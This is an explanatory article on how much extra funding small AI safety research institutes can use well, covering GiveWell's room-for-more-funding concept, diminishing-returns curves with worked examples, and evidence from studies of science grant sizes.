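# How much funding an AI safety research organisation can use well

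## What "room for more funding" means

Room for more funding is the amount of money an organisation could receive, beyond what it already expects, and still spend above a stated standard of value. The phrase comes from evaluating aid charities, and donors now also use it for AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Small non-profit institutes, which depend on gifts and grants, do much of that research.

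The value of a new donation to one of these institutes depends on what the institute would do with one dollar more than it would otherwise receive. It might put the dollar towards hiring a researcher it would otherwise turn away, or add it to a bank balance that already covers the next three years. Donors usually start from an institute's record, but even a good record reflects work that earlier donors paid for, and a new donation will pay for something else.

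### The terms

A hypothetical institute has ten staff and a budget of $2.5 million a year, which its current funders will renew. The director knows two good researchers who would join at a cost of $250,000 a year each, and nobody else she would want to hire. The institute's room for more funding is therefore $500,000 a year. It could spend more, but not on work she would defend.

The value those two researchers would add is the *marginal value* of money to the institute, or the good that the next dollar does. The *average value* is the good done by all the dollars so far, divided by their number. It may be far higher than the marginal value if the founder made an important discovery in the first year. The reference entry *Room for more funding* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective philanthropy, warns that past averages overstate what new money will do when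 returns diminish. In economic terms, marginal value is the slope of the institute's *returns curve*, which relates its whole budget to the whole value of its work.

A *funding bar* is the lowest marginal value at which a funder still gives. The funder's other options determine the bar. If the same $500,000 would do twice as much good at another institute, and the funder cannot pay for both, the two hires fall below the bar. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, measures aid programmes in multiples of the good done by giving cash to poor households. GiveWell (2021) described a hypothetical year in which it finds $5 million of malaria medication to fund in Chad and $5 million in Burkina Faso, each eight times as good as cash, and $20 million of cash transfers in Nigeria. If the bar is eight times cash, room for more funding is $10 million. If the bar is lowered to the value of cash, room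 for more funding is $30 million, even though the charities are the same. A figure for room for more funding therefore means little without the bar it assumes.

The balance between money and opportunities can also change quickly. In late 2021, GiveWell forecast that it would have $870 million available in 2022 and would find $740 million worth of needs to spend it on. By July 2022, it expected to have too little money for all the cost-effective opportunities it was finding (GiveWell, 2022).

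*Runway* is how long an organisation could operate on its reserves with no new income. If the invented institute has $1.25 million in the bank, its runway is six months. CharityWatch, which grades American charities, uses a similar measure called "years of available assets". It regards reserves of less than three years' expenses as reasonable, marks a charity down for holding three to five years' worth, and fails any charity with more than five.

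*Absorptive capacity* is how fast an organisation can raise its spending without its work falling below the bar. If the director can properly train only two newcomers a year, a gift of $5 million won't let her train more. Funding can arrive much faster than an organisation can hire, as it did at the institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding to draw mathematicians into AI safety. The institute's main backer approved $10 million twelve days after the first conversation, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its hiring plan is for 10–30 mathematicians by January and 30–100 by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

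An institute is *funding-constrained* if it has good candidates but no money to pay them, and *talent-constrained* if it has money but can't find suitable candidates at the pay it can offer.

### GiveWell's posts of December 2009

GiveWell set out the concept in five blog posts. In the first, *An essential question that no one is asking charities* (2009), it argued that a programme being proven and cheap is not enough reason to give, because more money may not expand it. Its clearest example was Aravind, an Indian eye-care system that restores sight at very low cost. Paying patients cover the cost of Aravind's free surgeries, so donations go to other work, such as distributing spectacles and food. GiveWell also pointed to charities' incentive to advertise their best programme, even long after it has stopped needing money.

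In the series' third post, *Some simple ways to check "room for more funding"*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2009) suggested that donors examine activities that make up at least half of a charity's budget, see whether its spending has been growing, and look at its reserves. Very low reserves suggest instability, and very high ones suggest that the charity cannot use the money it has. In its first year, GiveWell had also asked charities what they would do with more funding, but it learned little because they said what they thought a funder wanted to hear and often guessed wrong.

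Two more specific requests worked better. One, which GiveWell described in *Going deeper on "room for more funding"* (2009), was for strong proposals that had gone unfunded for lack of money. The other was for a scenario analysis, which states what the charity would do at each of several levels of income. VillageReach, which ran a vaccine logistics programme in Mozambique, supplied one, and GiveWell's *VillageReach's answer to the "room for more funding" question* gives the steps. VillageReach had enough money to work in one of two areas. It needed about $400,000 more to work in both over the next year, and a further $1.2 million over the full three years. Each year of expansion into other provinces would cost about $1 million. GiveWell said it would probably suspend its recommendation if VillageReach received more than $2.5 million over the next year.

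When GiveWell first asked VillageReach about its funding gap, the charity gave the minimum it needed to keep going, because funders normally want to know that. GiveWell wanted to know the maximum it could use well. The figures were still the charity's own projections, and GiveWell expected them to change, but it valued the fact that anyone could later compare the activities with the income. GiveWell had made that comparison by early 2011, and judged that VillageReach had met its short-term need and had room for about $1.4 million more over the next several years. This analysis takes so much time on both sides that GiveWell did it only for the charities it found most promising.

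### Why restricting a gift does not settle the question

A donor who likes one programme can restrict a gift to it, and the charity will honour the restriction in its accounts. GiveWell argued against relying on such restrictions, using as its main example Smile Train, which pays surgeons in poor countries to repair cleft lips and palates.

Smile Train's website implied that it performed surgeries for $250 each. In *Smile Train* (2009), GiveWell divided the charity's expenses, around $85 million, by the 90,000 to 95,000 surgeries it claimed for 2008, and got roughly $900. Direct payments for surgery made up less than half of spending. Another $23.6 million went on free information materials, and Smile Train also made grants to other cleft charities, including some that flew American surgeons abroad, an approach its own charts presented as costly. Smile Train had explained in 2006 that it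 was short of doctors. It paid for $250 surgeries wherever it could and had more money than it could use that way.

Some donors objected in the comments that training and equipment are part of what a surgery costs. That is a fair point about the average cost, but it does little to support the claim that another $250 buys another operation. GiveWell later noted a news report that Smile Train had been trying to make substantial unrestricted grants to Operation Smile, a rival it had accused of fabricating surgeries. This suggests that Smile Train was not short of cash.

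Suppose a donor gives Smile Train $1 million for surgeries only. GiveWell's *"Room for more funding" continued* explains that the charity might refuse the gift, but would more likely spend it on surgeries and move $1 million of its unrestricted money (money it may spend on anything within its mission) from surgeries to something else, such as leaflets. The number of surgeries would stay the same, and the donor would in effect have paid for leaflets. Such money is *fungible*, meaning that a gift for one purpose frees other money, so its real effect may be on something else.

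A restricted gift can still increase a programme's budget if it is larger than the unrestricted money already there. If a programme has $200,000 of unrestricted money and a donor restricts $1 million to it, the charity can move only the $200,000 elsewhere, so the programme's budget must grow by at least $800,000. The programme must also be able to use the extra money. GiveWell went through the accounts of major international charities, found that most had a sizeable pool of unrestricted money, and guessed that restrictions seldom change much. It advised donors to choose an organisation whose priorities they accept and give without restriction.

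The philosopher Toby Ord thought this too strong. He suggested in the comments that many charities, perhaps half, do not bother to undo their donors' preferences, though he said he had no first-hand knowledge. Another commenter replied that once a charity spends enough on a popular programme to advertise it, the charity gains almost nothing by spending more on it. Nobody in the exchange had data on how often donors' restrictions change what charities spend.

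Whether a gift for a specific purpose changes what a research institute does probably depends on the gift's size. A gift of $50,000 for a project the institute would have run anyway effectively goes into the general budget, even if the donor restricts it to that project, but a grant of several million dollars can create a new team. Money is also fungible between donors. If a large funder would have covered an institute's shortfall, a small donor who covers it first saves the large funder money, and the gift's real effect is whatever the large funder does with the savings. Economists call it *crowding out* when one source of money leads another donor to give less.

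### Why research is harder to judge than bed nets

The Against Malaria Foundation answered the request for unfunded proposals better than most. It showed GiveWell both the approved and the rejected proposals for distributing insecticide-treated nets, and GiveWell could see that money was the bottleneck. This kind of reasoning suits nets because they have a price, and the next thousand will do roughly what the last thousand did until no more places need them.

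Research has no such unit. Counting papers gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one, and much AI safety work aims to lower the probability of a catastrophe, but nobody can observe that probability directly. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder discussed here, finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates for single grants less useful in causes like this. Its staff instead set intermediate goals and use judgement to rank grants.

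Results are also rare and uneven. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, expects most of its early-stage grants in AI safety to yield little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. Donors can therefore learn less from a track record than they might hope. Suppose a good institute has a one-in-ten chance of an important result from each project, a mediocre one has a one-in-twenty chance, and each finishes twelve projects in three years. The good institute will have nothing important to show 28 per cent of the time, and the mediocre one 54 per cent. Three years without an important result should lower a funder's opinion of an institute somewhat, but the funder can't tell from that alone whether the institute is good or mediocre.

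Basnak, a grantmaker who funds groups that raise money for effective charities, says that when an organisation's costs are mostly staff, she thinks about particular roles and what each would make possible, rather than a smooth curve of diminishing returns. She adds that a new hire can be worth more per dollar than earlier spending. The same reasoning fits a research institute, where the value of the next $250,000 depends heavily on who takes the job. Some of that value may appear years later, when a researcher trained at one institute does their best work at another. An institute can still write a scenario analysis like VillageReach's, but it will mostly list hires. A funder can check afterwards whether the institute made those hires, but will find it much harder to judge their value.

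### Small institutes and their funders

A small AI safety institute has between five and fifty staff. Most are researchers, often including the director, and a few people handle hiring, accounts and events. Salaries make up most of the budget. Institutes that run experiments on AI models also pay for computing, while those that work on mathematics or policy need much less. Income often comes from a few large funders, sometimes from one. Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

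Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money chiefly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks outside "recommenders" to read applications. One of them, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021 but by 2025 saw more good ones than the fund could support (thezvi, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, 2025). The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million and averaging a little over $40,000. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, with grants typically below $150,000.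 The Alignment Project, created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million and usually gives between £50,000 and £1 million a project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

Coefficient Giving's recent grants give some idea of how much money leading institutes now handle, although an institute may have other income or save part of a grant. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, about $35 million a year (whether this includes the $36 million is unclear). Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. That is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey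 Irving, received $160 million at the start.

These sums are large for the kind of institute described above. At $350,000 a person, $35 million would pay for a hundred people. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging the grantees it believes in to plan for more computing and higher salaries, so some of the money may go towards spending more on each researcher. Its programme for founders of new AI safety organisations offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale.

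More money may follow. All seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times the total that Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, had ever given. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* found non-profits preparing to grow. Nobody knows how much of the money will reach AI safety, or when.

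The funders are less independent of one another than they might seem. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the employees of AI companies, hold much of their wealth in AI. If AI shares fell sharply, an institute with four funders could have all four cut back in the same year, and its runway would matter more than how many donors it had.

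## What theory says about the right budget

A funder who wants to do the most good should add to an institute's budget until the marginal value of money there falls to the funding bar, because beyond that point the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. To divide money among several institutes, the funder should give to the one where marginal value is highest, switching whenever another overtakes it, until the money runs out. Marginal value is then about the same at every institute that received money, and that value is the bar.

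Max Dalton's *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) gives three meanings of "funding gap". In the strict sense, money beyond a certain level achieves nothing, though Dalton suspects that nobody really believes this. A relative gap ends where another organisation becomes a better use of the money, so it shrinks when the alternatives improve. Room for more funding, as defined earlier, is a relative gap. In a robust relative gap, marginal value drops so sharply at one level of funding that many different bars give the same gap. The invented institute with two good candidates and nobody else worth hiring is an example. If both candidates are well above the bar, its room for more funding is $500,000 a year even if the funder has misjudged the bar somewhat.

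### The shape of the returns curve

To apply the rule, a funder needs some idea of how quickly marginal value falls as the budget grows. Nobody can observe this directly, so the funder has to assume a curve.

The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good and halves the value of the next dollar. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that this is a good first approximation for any area with many dissimilar, one-off problems, such as a research field. Suppose a field contains equally valuable problems that cost $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $8 million to solve, and researchers start with the cheapest. They solve one problem after spending $1 million in total, two after $3 million, three after $7 million and four after $15 million, so each further solution requires roughly doubling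 total spending. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic when a field is new and lower when most of its problems have been solved.

But his law describes a whole field, and an institute is a small part of one. If a field spends $400 million a year and one institute grows from $2 million to $4 million, the field's total rises by half a per cent, and the marginal value of work in the field falls by about as much. If the institute's own marginal value halves, the cause must lie inside the institute, which may have run short of good ideas, good candidates or managers' time. The argument about fields therefore doesn't show that a logarithmic curve describes an institute well, though it may still do so.

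On some curves, marginal value falls more slowly than on the logarithmic one. Holden Karnofsky once guessed that, at the margin he was considering, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. He did not claim that this held at every scale, but Dalton works out that if it did, value would grow roughly as the budget raised to the power 0.3. Marginal value would then fall by 38 per cent when the budget doubled, compared with 50 per cent on the logarithmic curve.

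A steeper curve is plausible when an institute depends on something that is hard to buy more of, such as the founder's guidance or the few people who can do a certain kind of mathematics. If marginal value falls with the square of the budget, doubling the budget cuts it to a quarter. A funder could roughly estimate the steepness by asking the director how much she could spend in total if she accepted hires who added half as much value per dollar as the weakest hire she would make now. If she could spend twice as much as she does now, her curve is about logarithmic. If she could spend only about 40 per cent more, her marginal value is closer to falling with the square of the budget.

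Both curves are smooth, but an institute hires whole people. Suppose it has four candidates who would each cost $250,000 a year, and that a dollar spent on them would do 4, 2.5, 1.2 and 0.7 times as much good as a dollar at the bar. Its room for more funding is $750,000, enough for the three above the bar. A gift of $600,000 pays for two of them and leaves $100,000, which does little until somebody gives the other $150,000 needed to hire the third. The essay *concave and convex altruism*, which credits many of its ideas to Toby Ord, calls such projects lumpy. It suggests that donors coordinate, for instance through platforms that return everyone's money if a project misses its target.

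The steps in funding between one hire and the next matter less to a small donor than they seem to. Someone who gives $50,000 without knowing how close the institute is to its next hire has about a one-in-five chance of completing the sum needed for that hire, so on average the gift pays for a fifth of a researcher. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017), Dalton and Cotton-Barratt give three reasons to expect returns to fall smoothly.

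- Opportunities usually vary in value without big gaps between one and the next.
- Even if there is a hard ceiling, donors don't know where it is. If an institute is equally likely to find one, two, three or four good hires, money for the first will certainly be used, money for the second has a 75 per cent chance of being used, money for the third 50 per cent and money for the fourth 25 per cent.
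- Money an institute can't spend on research this year can go into reserves, or into building the capacity to do more research later.

The argument about reserves is weaker than the other two. A larger reserve lets next year's donors give elsewhere and saves senior staff some time on fundraising. A surplus dollar therefore still has some value, but this gives a donor no reason to prefer this institute to another that could use the money now. Dalton and Cotton-Barratt generally prefer smooth curves for these reasons, though they concede that a stated gap is easier to explain and helps donors coordinate. For example, if one charity has a gap of $5 million and another has a gap of $2 million, donors can split their money five to two.

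The marginal rule can fail when returns rise before they fall. A new institute might need $1 million a year for a director, an office and a core team before it produces any research. Suppose each dollar between $1 million and $3 million then does twice as much good as it would elsewhere, and each dollar beyond $3 million does less good than it would elsewhere. A $1.5 million budget would do as much good as $1 million spent elsewhere, while a $3 million budget would do as much as $4 million. The right budget is $3 million or nothing, because a cautious grant of half that size is worse than either.

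A funder who considered only the value of the first dollar would never start such an institute. With an S-shaped curve like this, the right budget must meet two conditions. Marginal value must have fallen to the bar, and the budget as a whole must do more good than the same money would do elsewhere. The second condition applies when a funder is paying for the whole budget. A donor who adds to a budget that others have already secured can ignore the start-up costs.

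Errors of judgement also matter more when returns follow an S-shaped curve. If marginal returns fall smoothly, a funder with a slightly lower opinion of an institute should give it a slightly smaller grant. *Concave and convex altruism* points out that on an S-shaped curve, a borderline project deserves either a large grant or none. A small change of opinion can therefore decide whether the project gets several million dollars.

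### A worked example

A hypothetical institute spends $2.0 million a year. Fixed costs such as accounting, insurance and a minimal office take $0.4 million, and research takes $1.6 million. The marginal value of money there is now three times the bar.

Suppose first that value grows with the logarithm of research spending, so that marginal value is proportional to 1/(budget − 0.4), with the budget in millions of dollars. At the current research spending of $1.6 million, marginal value is three times the bar, so it falls to the bar when research spending triples to $4.8 million. Adding the $0.4 million of fixed costs gives a right budget of $5.2 million, so the institute has room for $3.2 million more a year.

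Suppose instead that marginal value is proportional to 1/(budget − 0.4)², with the budget in millions of dollars. Marginal value then falls to a third when research spending grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, to $2.77 million. That makes the right budget about $3.17 million and the room for more funding about $1.17 million. The same calculation with Karnofsky's guess gives a right budget of about $8.1 million.

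If the institute can hire only fast enough to raise its spending by half in a year, it can use at most $1.0 million more next year, whichever curve is right.

| Assumed curve | Right budget | Room for more funding | Usable next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky's guess (10 times the money, twice the good) | $8.1M | $6.1M | $1.0M |
| Logarithmic | $5.2M | $3.2M | $1.0M |
| Square | $3.17M | $1.17M | $1.0M |

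The choice of curve starts to affect the right budget in the second year. On the logarithmic curve, the institute can grow to $4.5 million that year and $5.2 million in the third. On the square curve, it should add only another $170,000 and then stop growing.

In this example, how much a donor should give an institute depends more on the curvature of its returns and its rate of growth than on its present quality. An institute at twice the bar with a logarithmic curve has room for $1.6 million. So does an institute at four times the bar with a square curve, although a dollar there now does twice as much good. The growth limit makes present quality matter even less in the short run. On the logarithmic curve, an institute can use the same $1.0 million next year whether its marginal value is now 1.7 times the bar or ten times. Quality still decides whether an institute should get more money at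 all, and it affects how large the institute should eventually become.

A funder can also calculate how much good it would lose by assuming the wrong curve, leaving the growth limit aside. If it assumes the logarithmic curve and adds $3.2 million a year, but the square curve is the true one, the first $1.17 million does more good than it would elsewhere and the remaining $2.03 million does less. These effects cancel exactly, so the funder would have done as much good by giving the institute nothing extra. If it instead adds only $1.17 million when the curve is logarithmic, it still gets most of the benefit. It loses as much good as about $0.6 million a year would do at the bar, and can correct the mistake the following year. This favours raising a budget in stages when the curve is unknown, provided the institute can rely on the next stage if the first goes well.

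### Why managers limit growth

The example assumed that spending could grow by at most half in a year. The economist Edith Penrose explained why such a limit exists in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She had spent time inside an American company, Hercules Powder, and wanted to know whether all firms have an inherent limit on how fast they can grow. According to *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy* (Michie and Oughton, 2024), she concluded that the main limit was the capability of the firm's managers.

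A firm can hire more managers, but it can't hire people who already know how the firm works and have experience working together. New managers have to learn that on the job, and existing managers have to teach them. Joe Mahoney (2009) argues in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* that a firm becomes less efficient if it grows faster than its people can gain this experience. Once the newcomers have settled in, the managers who trained them have time for the next round of growth. Penrose's limit therefore applies to how fast a firm grows, and a firm that grows slowly enough may still become very large.

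In a research institute, senior researchers do much of the work of training newcomers. Suppose an institute of ten has four supervisors, and each can train one newcomer a year. Newcomers need two years before they can supervise anyone, and nobody leaves. The institute will have 14 staff after one year, 18 after two, 26 after three and 38 after four. The director could instead ask each supervisor to take three newcomers and reach 22 staff in the first year, but the supervisors would have much less time for their own research, and the newcomers would probably learn less from them.

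The limit is therefore less rigid than it looked in the worked example. An institute can nearly always grow faster by accepting worse work for a while, so the marginal value of money depends on both the amount and how quickly the institute has to spend it. An extra $3 million spread over three years may be well above the bar even if the same amount spent in one year would be below it.

*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* found some evidence for Penrose's argument among Japanese firms that had entered American industries. In industries with high levels of unionisation, globalisation and tacit knowledge (which is hard to write down), firms that expanded rapidly in one period grew less in the next. Research skill is also hard to write down, so the comparison with an institute is reasonable. However, the study measured company growth, and an institute could keep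 growing while the quality of its research fell.

### Combining money and people

A *production function* states how much output a given combination of inputs produces. Suppose an institute's output is proportional to R^0.5 × M^0.3, where R is its number of researchers and M is its spending on everything else, such as computing and support staff. Both powers are invented for illustration. Doubling the other spending alone raises output by 23 per cent, doubling the number of researchers alone raises it by 41 per cent, and doubling both raises it by 74 per cent. Money is therefore worth more to an institute that can also find more researchers.

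In the extreme case where inputs work only in fixed proportions, each researcher needs a certain amount of computing and gains nothing from more, so extra money for computing achieves nothing until the institute hires another researcher. Most institutes are probably less extreme than this. A group that runs experiments on large models can put more computing to use than a group that proves theorems.

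Higher pay can also attract more people. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours accepts that money can always buy talent at some price. But it argues that this is slow and expensive in a talent-constrained field, because employers must pay unusually high salaries or wait for new people to train.

Hiring another researcher can cost more than that researcher's salary. Suppose an institute pays ten researchers $200,000 each, and the next suitable candidate won't come for less than $250,000. If the director has to raise everyone else's pay to match, the new researcher costs $250,000 plus ten rises of $50,000, or $750,000 a year. The higher pay might persuade some existing staff to stay, which would recover part of the cost. But a hire who would clearly be worth $250,000 a year may not be worth $750,000, in which case the institute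 would be talent-constrained even with plenty of money.

### Expected and unexpected money

A pledge can reduce an institute's room for more funding before any money arrives. If current funders have pledged to raise the annual funding of the institute in the worked example by $1.2 million, its room on the logarithmic curve falls from $3.2 million to $2.0 million. A new donor who ignores the pledge will overestimate the effect of a gift.

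Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point about whole fields in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*. He thinks returns probably fall faster in work meant to protect the long-term future than in work on present-day problems. But he argues that returns in long-term work depend on the total that people will ever spend on it, so new money lowers them only if it exceeds what donors already expected. For example, if a funder has already allowed for the money pledged by Anthropic's co-founders, it has no reason to lower its bar for grants when the money arrives, and it should raise the bar if the money doesn't come.

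Expected money can also do more good than the same amount arriving unexpectedly, because an institute can plan around it. If a donor promises $1 million a year for three years, the director can offer four people stable jobs and start a project that needs all of them. If the same $1 million arrives in twenty unpredictable gifts during the year, she can't responsibly offer anyone a long contract based on the first few. She is more likely to spend each gift on the next item on her list, such as a workshop or a short contract, or to put it into reserves.

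An early promise is especially valuable when the returns curve is S-shaped, because the institute needs to know it will get past the unproductive phase. It is less useful if the institute has no better plan for $1 million than for $50,000. It also conflicts somewhat with the advice to raise budgets in stages. A donor can get part of both benefits by agreeing in advance what the institute must achieve to receive the next increase, such as making three good hires without losing any of its supervisors.

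### Whether small organisations have declining returns

*Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2015, argues that the marginal value of growth usually rises while a charity is small, because economies of scale outweigh the loss of its best opportunities as they are used up. Marginal value falls later, so total impact follows an S-shaped curve as the charity grows. The article therefore objects to donors' common assumption that a charity's fifth employee achieves less than its fourth.

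Economies of scale come from several sources. In a one-person organisation, the founder does the accounts, the fundraising and the actual work, whereas a larger one can employ specialists. Fixed costs, such as registering the charity, take up a smaller share of a bigger budget. Ideas also become easier to spread once many people have accepted them. 80,000 Hours added that companies tend to expand until their returns decline, but charities raise money so inefficiently that many may never reach that point. It guessed that returns might start to decline only after hundreds of hires, and that donors were putting too much into new projects and too little into expanding small ones.

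80,000 Hours used the example of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. The group had five staff and about 1,000 pledges, and its membership had roughly doubled in 2014. 80,000 Hours guessed that taking the pledge demanded about as much of people as being vegetarian, and so estimated that the group had reached 0.01 per cent of its potential members. The cost of each new member was also falling.

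The falling cost is weaker evidence than it looks. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the example of a photographer who has to travel and set up equipment before taking any pictures. The average cost of a picture falls as the photographer takes more, even if each extra picture costs the same. Similarly, the average cost of a charity's work can fall as it spreads its fixed costs, while the marginal value of money stays level or even falls slowly.

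Peter McCluskey, an investor who donated to AI risk organisations, replied in *How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?* (December 2015). He thought it plausible that groups promoting causes to the public gain economies of scale from a well-known name or growing social acceptance, but less so for research. He expected returns in most organisations to decline after two or three people, because founders have more influence on the important decisions than later employees do, and because if only a few people are good enough for a kind of research, only a small organisation can consist mostly of them.

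McCluskey also disagreed about new organisations, which he expected to have too little money. They have no results to show, they are often bad at fundraising, and large grants can take months to arrive after a funder approves them. Another reason he wanted many small research groups was that researchers working on risks from advanced AI get little feedback on whether they are right. A large institute might therefore spend years on a false assumption that nobody there questions. Several independent groups are less likely to share the same mistake.

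Neither side had measured the returns of research organisations, so both were partly guessing. McCluskey's point about scarce talent seems right for a small theory group whose work depends on a few exceptional people. It is less convincing for an institute that runs large experiments, where one good engineer can build tools that ten researchers use. A later researcher who is less able than the founders can also be good value there, because the institute has already paid for its office, accounts and software. His argument for several independent groups would still count against putting all the money into one large institute.

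The marginal rule assumes that an organisation spends on its best opportunities first, but a small institute may not. A director with very little money may keep paying for research and put off hiring an operations manager because the benefit of the new post is harder to prove. If she spends half her week on payroll and visas, an operations manager at $120,000 a year could free that time for research, which might be worth more than the last researcher she hired. This would also explain Basnak's observation that a new hire can do more good per dollar than earlier spending.

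The gain from such a hire may not be repeated, since a second operations manager would free much less of the director's time. A funder who sees a lean institute improve after its first large grant therefore can't assume that the next grant will help as much. The funder would learn more by asking the director which posts she has been putting off, and what she would do with further money once she had filled them.

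## What studies of scientific funding have found

Economists and information scientists have tried to measure how university scientists' output changes with their funding. They compare the grants researchers received with the papers they later published and the citations those papers attracted. Most find that better-funded scientists produce more, but less than in proportion to the money. Showing that the money caused the difference is harder, and there is much less evidence on whole institutions.

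### Money per scientist

The usual method is to plot the logarithm of each researcher's output against the logarithm of their funding and measure the slope. A slope of 1 means that researchers with twice the money produce twice as much, while a slope of 0.5 means that they produce only 41 per cent more.

In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Fortin and Currie applied this method to 374 researchers who won grants in 2002 from NSERC, which funds most scientists in Canadian universities. They added up four years of each researcher's grants and counted the papers each published from 2003 to 2006. In *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016), Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues used a similar method on 12,720 researchers in Quebec's universities, with fifteen years of grants. They also repeated the calculation without outliers, the few researchers who most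 affected the slope. The table converts the slopes from both studies into extra papers.

| Researchers | Number | Extra papers when funding doubles | Without outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, animal biology | 126 | 32% | not calculated |
| Canada, chemistry | 109 | 79% | not calculated |
| Canada, ecology and evolution | 139 | 31% | not calculated |
| Quebec, health | 4,742 | 19% | 32% |
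| Quebec, natural sciences and engineering | 3,142 | 25% | 90% |
| Quebec, social sciences | 4,836 | 14% | 56% |

Removing the outliers changes the results a lot, especially in the natural sciences and engineering. There, the slope for papers among the most-cited tenth of their speciality rises from 0.24 to 1.22, which means that better-funded researchers produce more such papers per dollar. The outliers included the 20 best-funded researchers in each broad field. In the natural sciences and engineering, those 20 received on average 40 times as much money as everyone else and published five times as many papers.

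Mongeon and colleagues looked up these outliers and found many deans and heads of department among them. They suggest that some may have lent their reputations to applications while others did the research. If so, part of the poor return on the largest grants comes from crediting money to people who didn't spend it. But even without the outliers, a smoothed curve still turns down in the natural sciences and engineering above about C$300,000 a year.

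Going by the slopes for all Quebec researchers, marginal value falls by 38 to 47 per cent each time funding doubles, a rate between Karnofsky's guess and the logarithmic curve. With outliers excluded, the fall for papers in the natural sciences and engineering is only 5 per cent. The method assumes that output keeps growing as some power of funding, so it can't detect a curve much steeper than these. The studies therefore can't rule out the square curve for an institute that depends on a few scarce people.

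The smaller Canadian study is also less conclusive than its abstract suggests. For total citations, the slopes ranged from 0.73 to 1.14, and Fortin and Currie could not statistically distinguish any of them from 1. More strikingly, differences in grants accounted for only 3 to 28 per cent of the variation in researchers' output, depending on the field and measure, so two researchers with the same grant often had very different results.

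That variation gives a separate argument for small grants. A researcher with twice the average funding could expect their most-cited paper to get 58 per cent more citations than the best paper of one researcher with average funding. But the same money would fund two average researchers, giving two chances of a highly cited paper. On Fortin and Currie's estimates, the better-funded researcher's best paper got 14 per cent fewer citations than the best paper from a random pair.

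### The American attempt to cap grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, tried to base a policy on this kind of evidence. *Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists* (Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2017), the main analysis, was written by NIH staff. It covered 71,936 researchers and found diminishing returns in citations. In May 2017, NIH announced that it would limit each scientist to the equivalent of three standard research grants, but it dropped the plan a month later after many researchers protested.

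Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, argued that NIH should have gone further. He read the NIH analysis as showing that returns peak when a researcher receives about $400,000 a year, and that an extra dollar does only 25 to 40 per cent as much good at $200,000 or $800,000. He proposed those two amounts as the minimum and maximum, which he calculated would free enough money for about 10,500 more researchers. A reviewer of the paper questioned the minimum. The reviewer found 2,019 standard grants below $200,000 for 2015, but more than half were supplements to other grants, so they did not represent poorly funded laboratories.

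In a case study for Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, the biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to how NIH had interpreted its graphs. NIH had plotted both funding and output on logarithmic scales and pointed out that the curve became less steep. On such scales, a flattening curve means that each doubling of funding multiplies output by less than the previous doubling did, but each extra dollar may still add more output than the last. Suppose output is 1 unit with $100,000, 8 units with $200,000 and 32 units with $400,000. The first doubling multiplies output by eight and the second by only four, but the second $100,000 adds 7 units and the next $200,000 adds an average of 12 units per $100,000.

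Bergstrom mentioned another scientist's attempt to redraw the NIH curve on ordinary scales. The result appeared to be S-shaped, with returns rising at first and falling later, but Bergstrom did not claim that returns do rise. His objection may also affect Wahls's figure of $400,000, which comes from the slopes of the same NIH curves. A second critique, *The data and analysis underlying NIH's decision to cap research support*, questioned the NIH measures of grant support and scientific output.

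The idea of limiting grants per scientist has since returned, with R&D World reporting in 2026 that NIH was proposing a maximum of four, which the agency said could free up to $3.5 billion.

The wider literature broadly agrees with NIH. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers and found 19 studies that compared grant size with scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants brought worse results, no detectable benefit, or benefits that levelled off or shrank above some point. The other two found positive effects but did not look for such a point. Few of the 17 agree on where the point is. At one NIH institute, output rose only modestly once a laboratory had more than about $250,000 to $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. At another, returns on basic research diminished only for grants above about $4.5 million.

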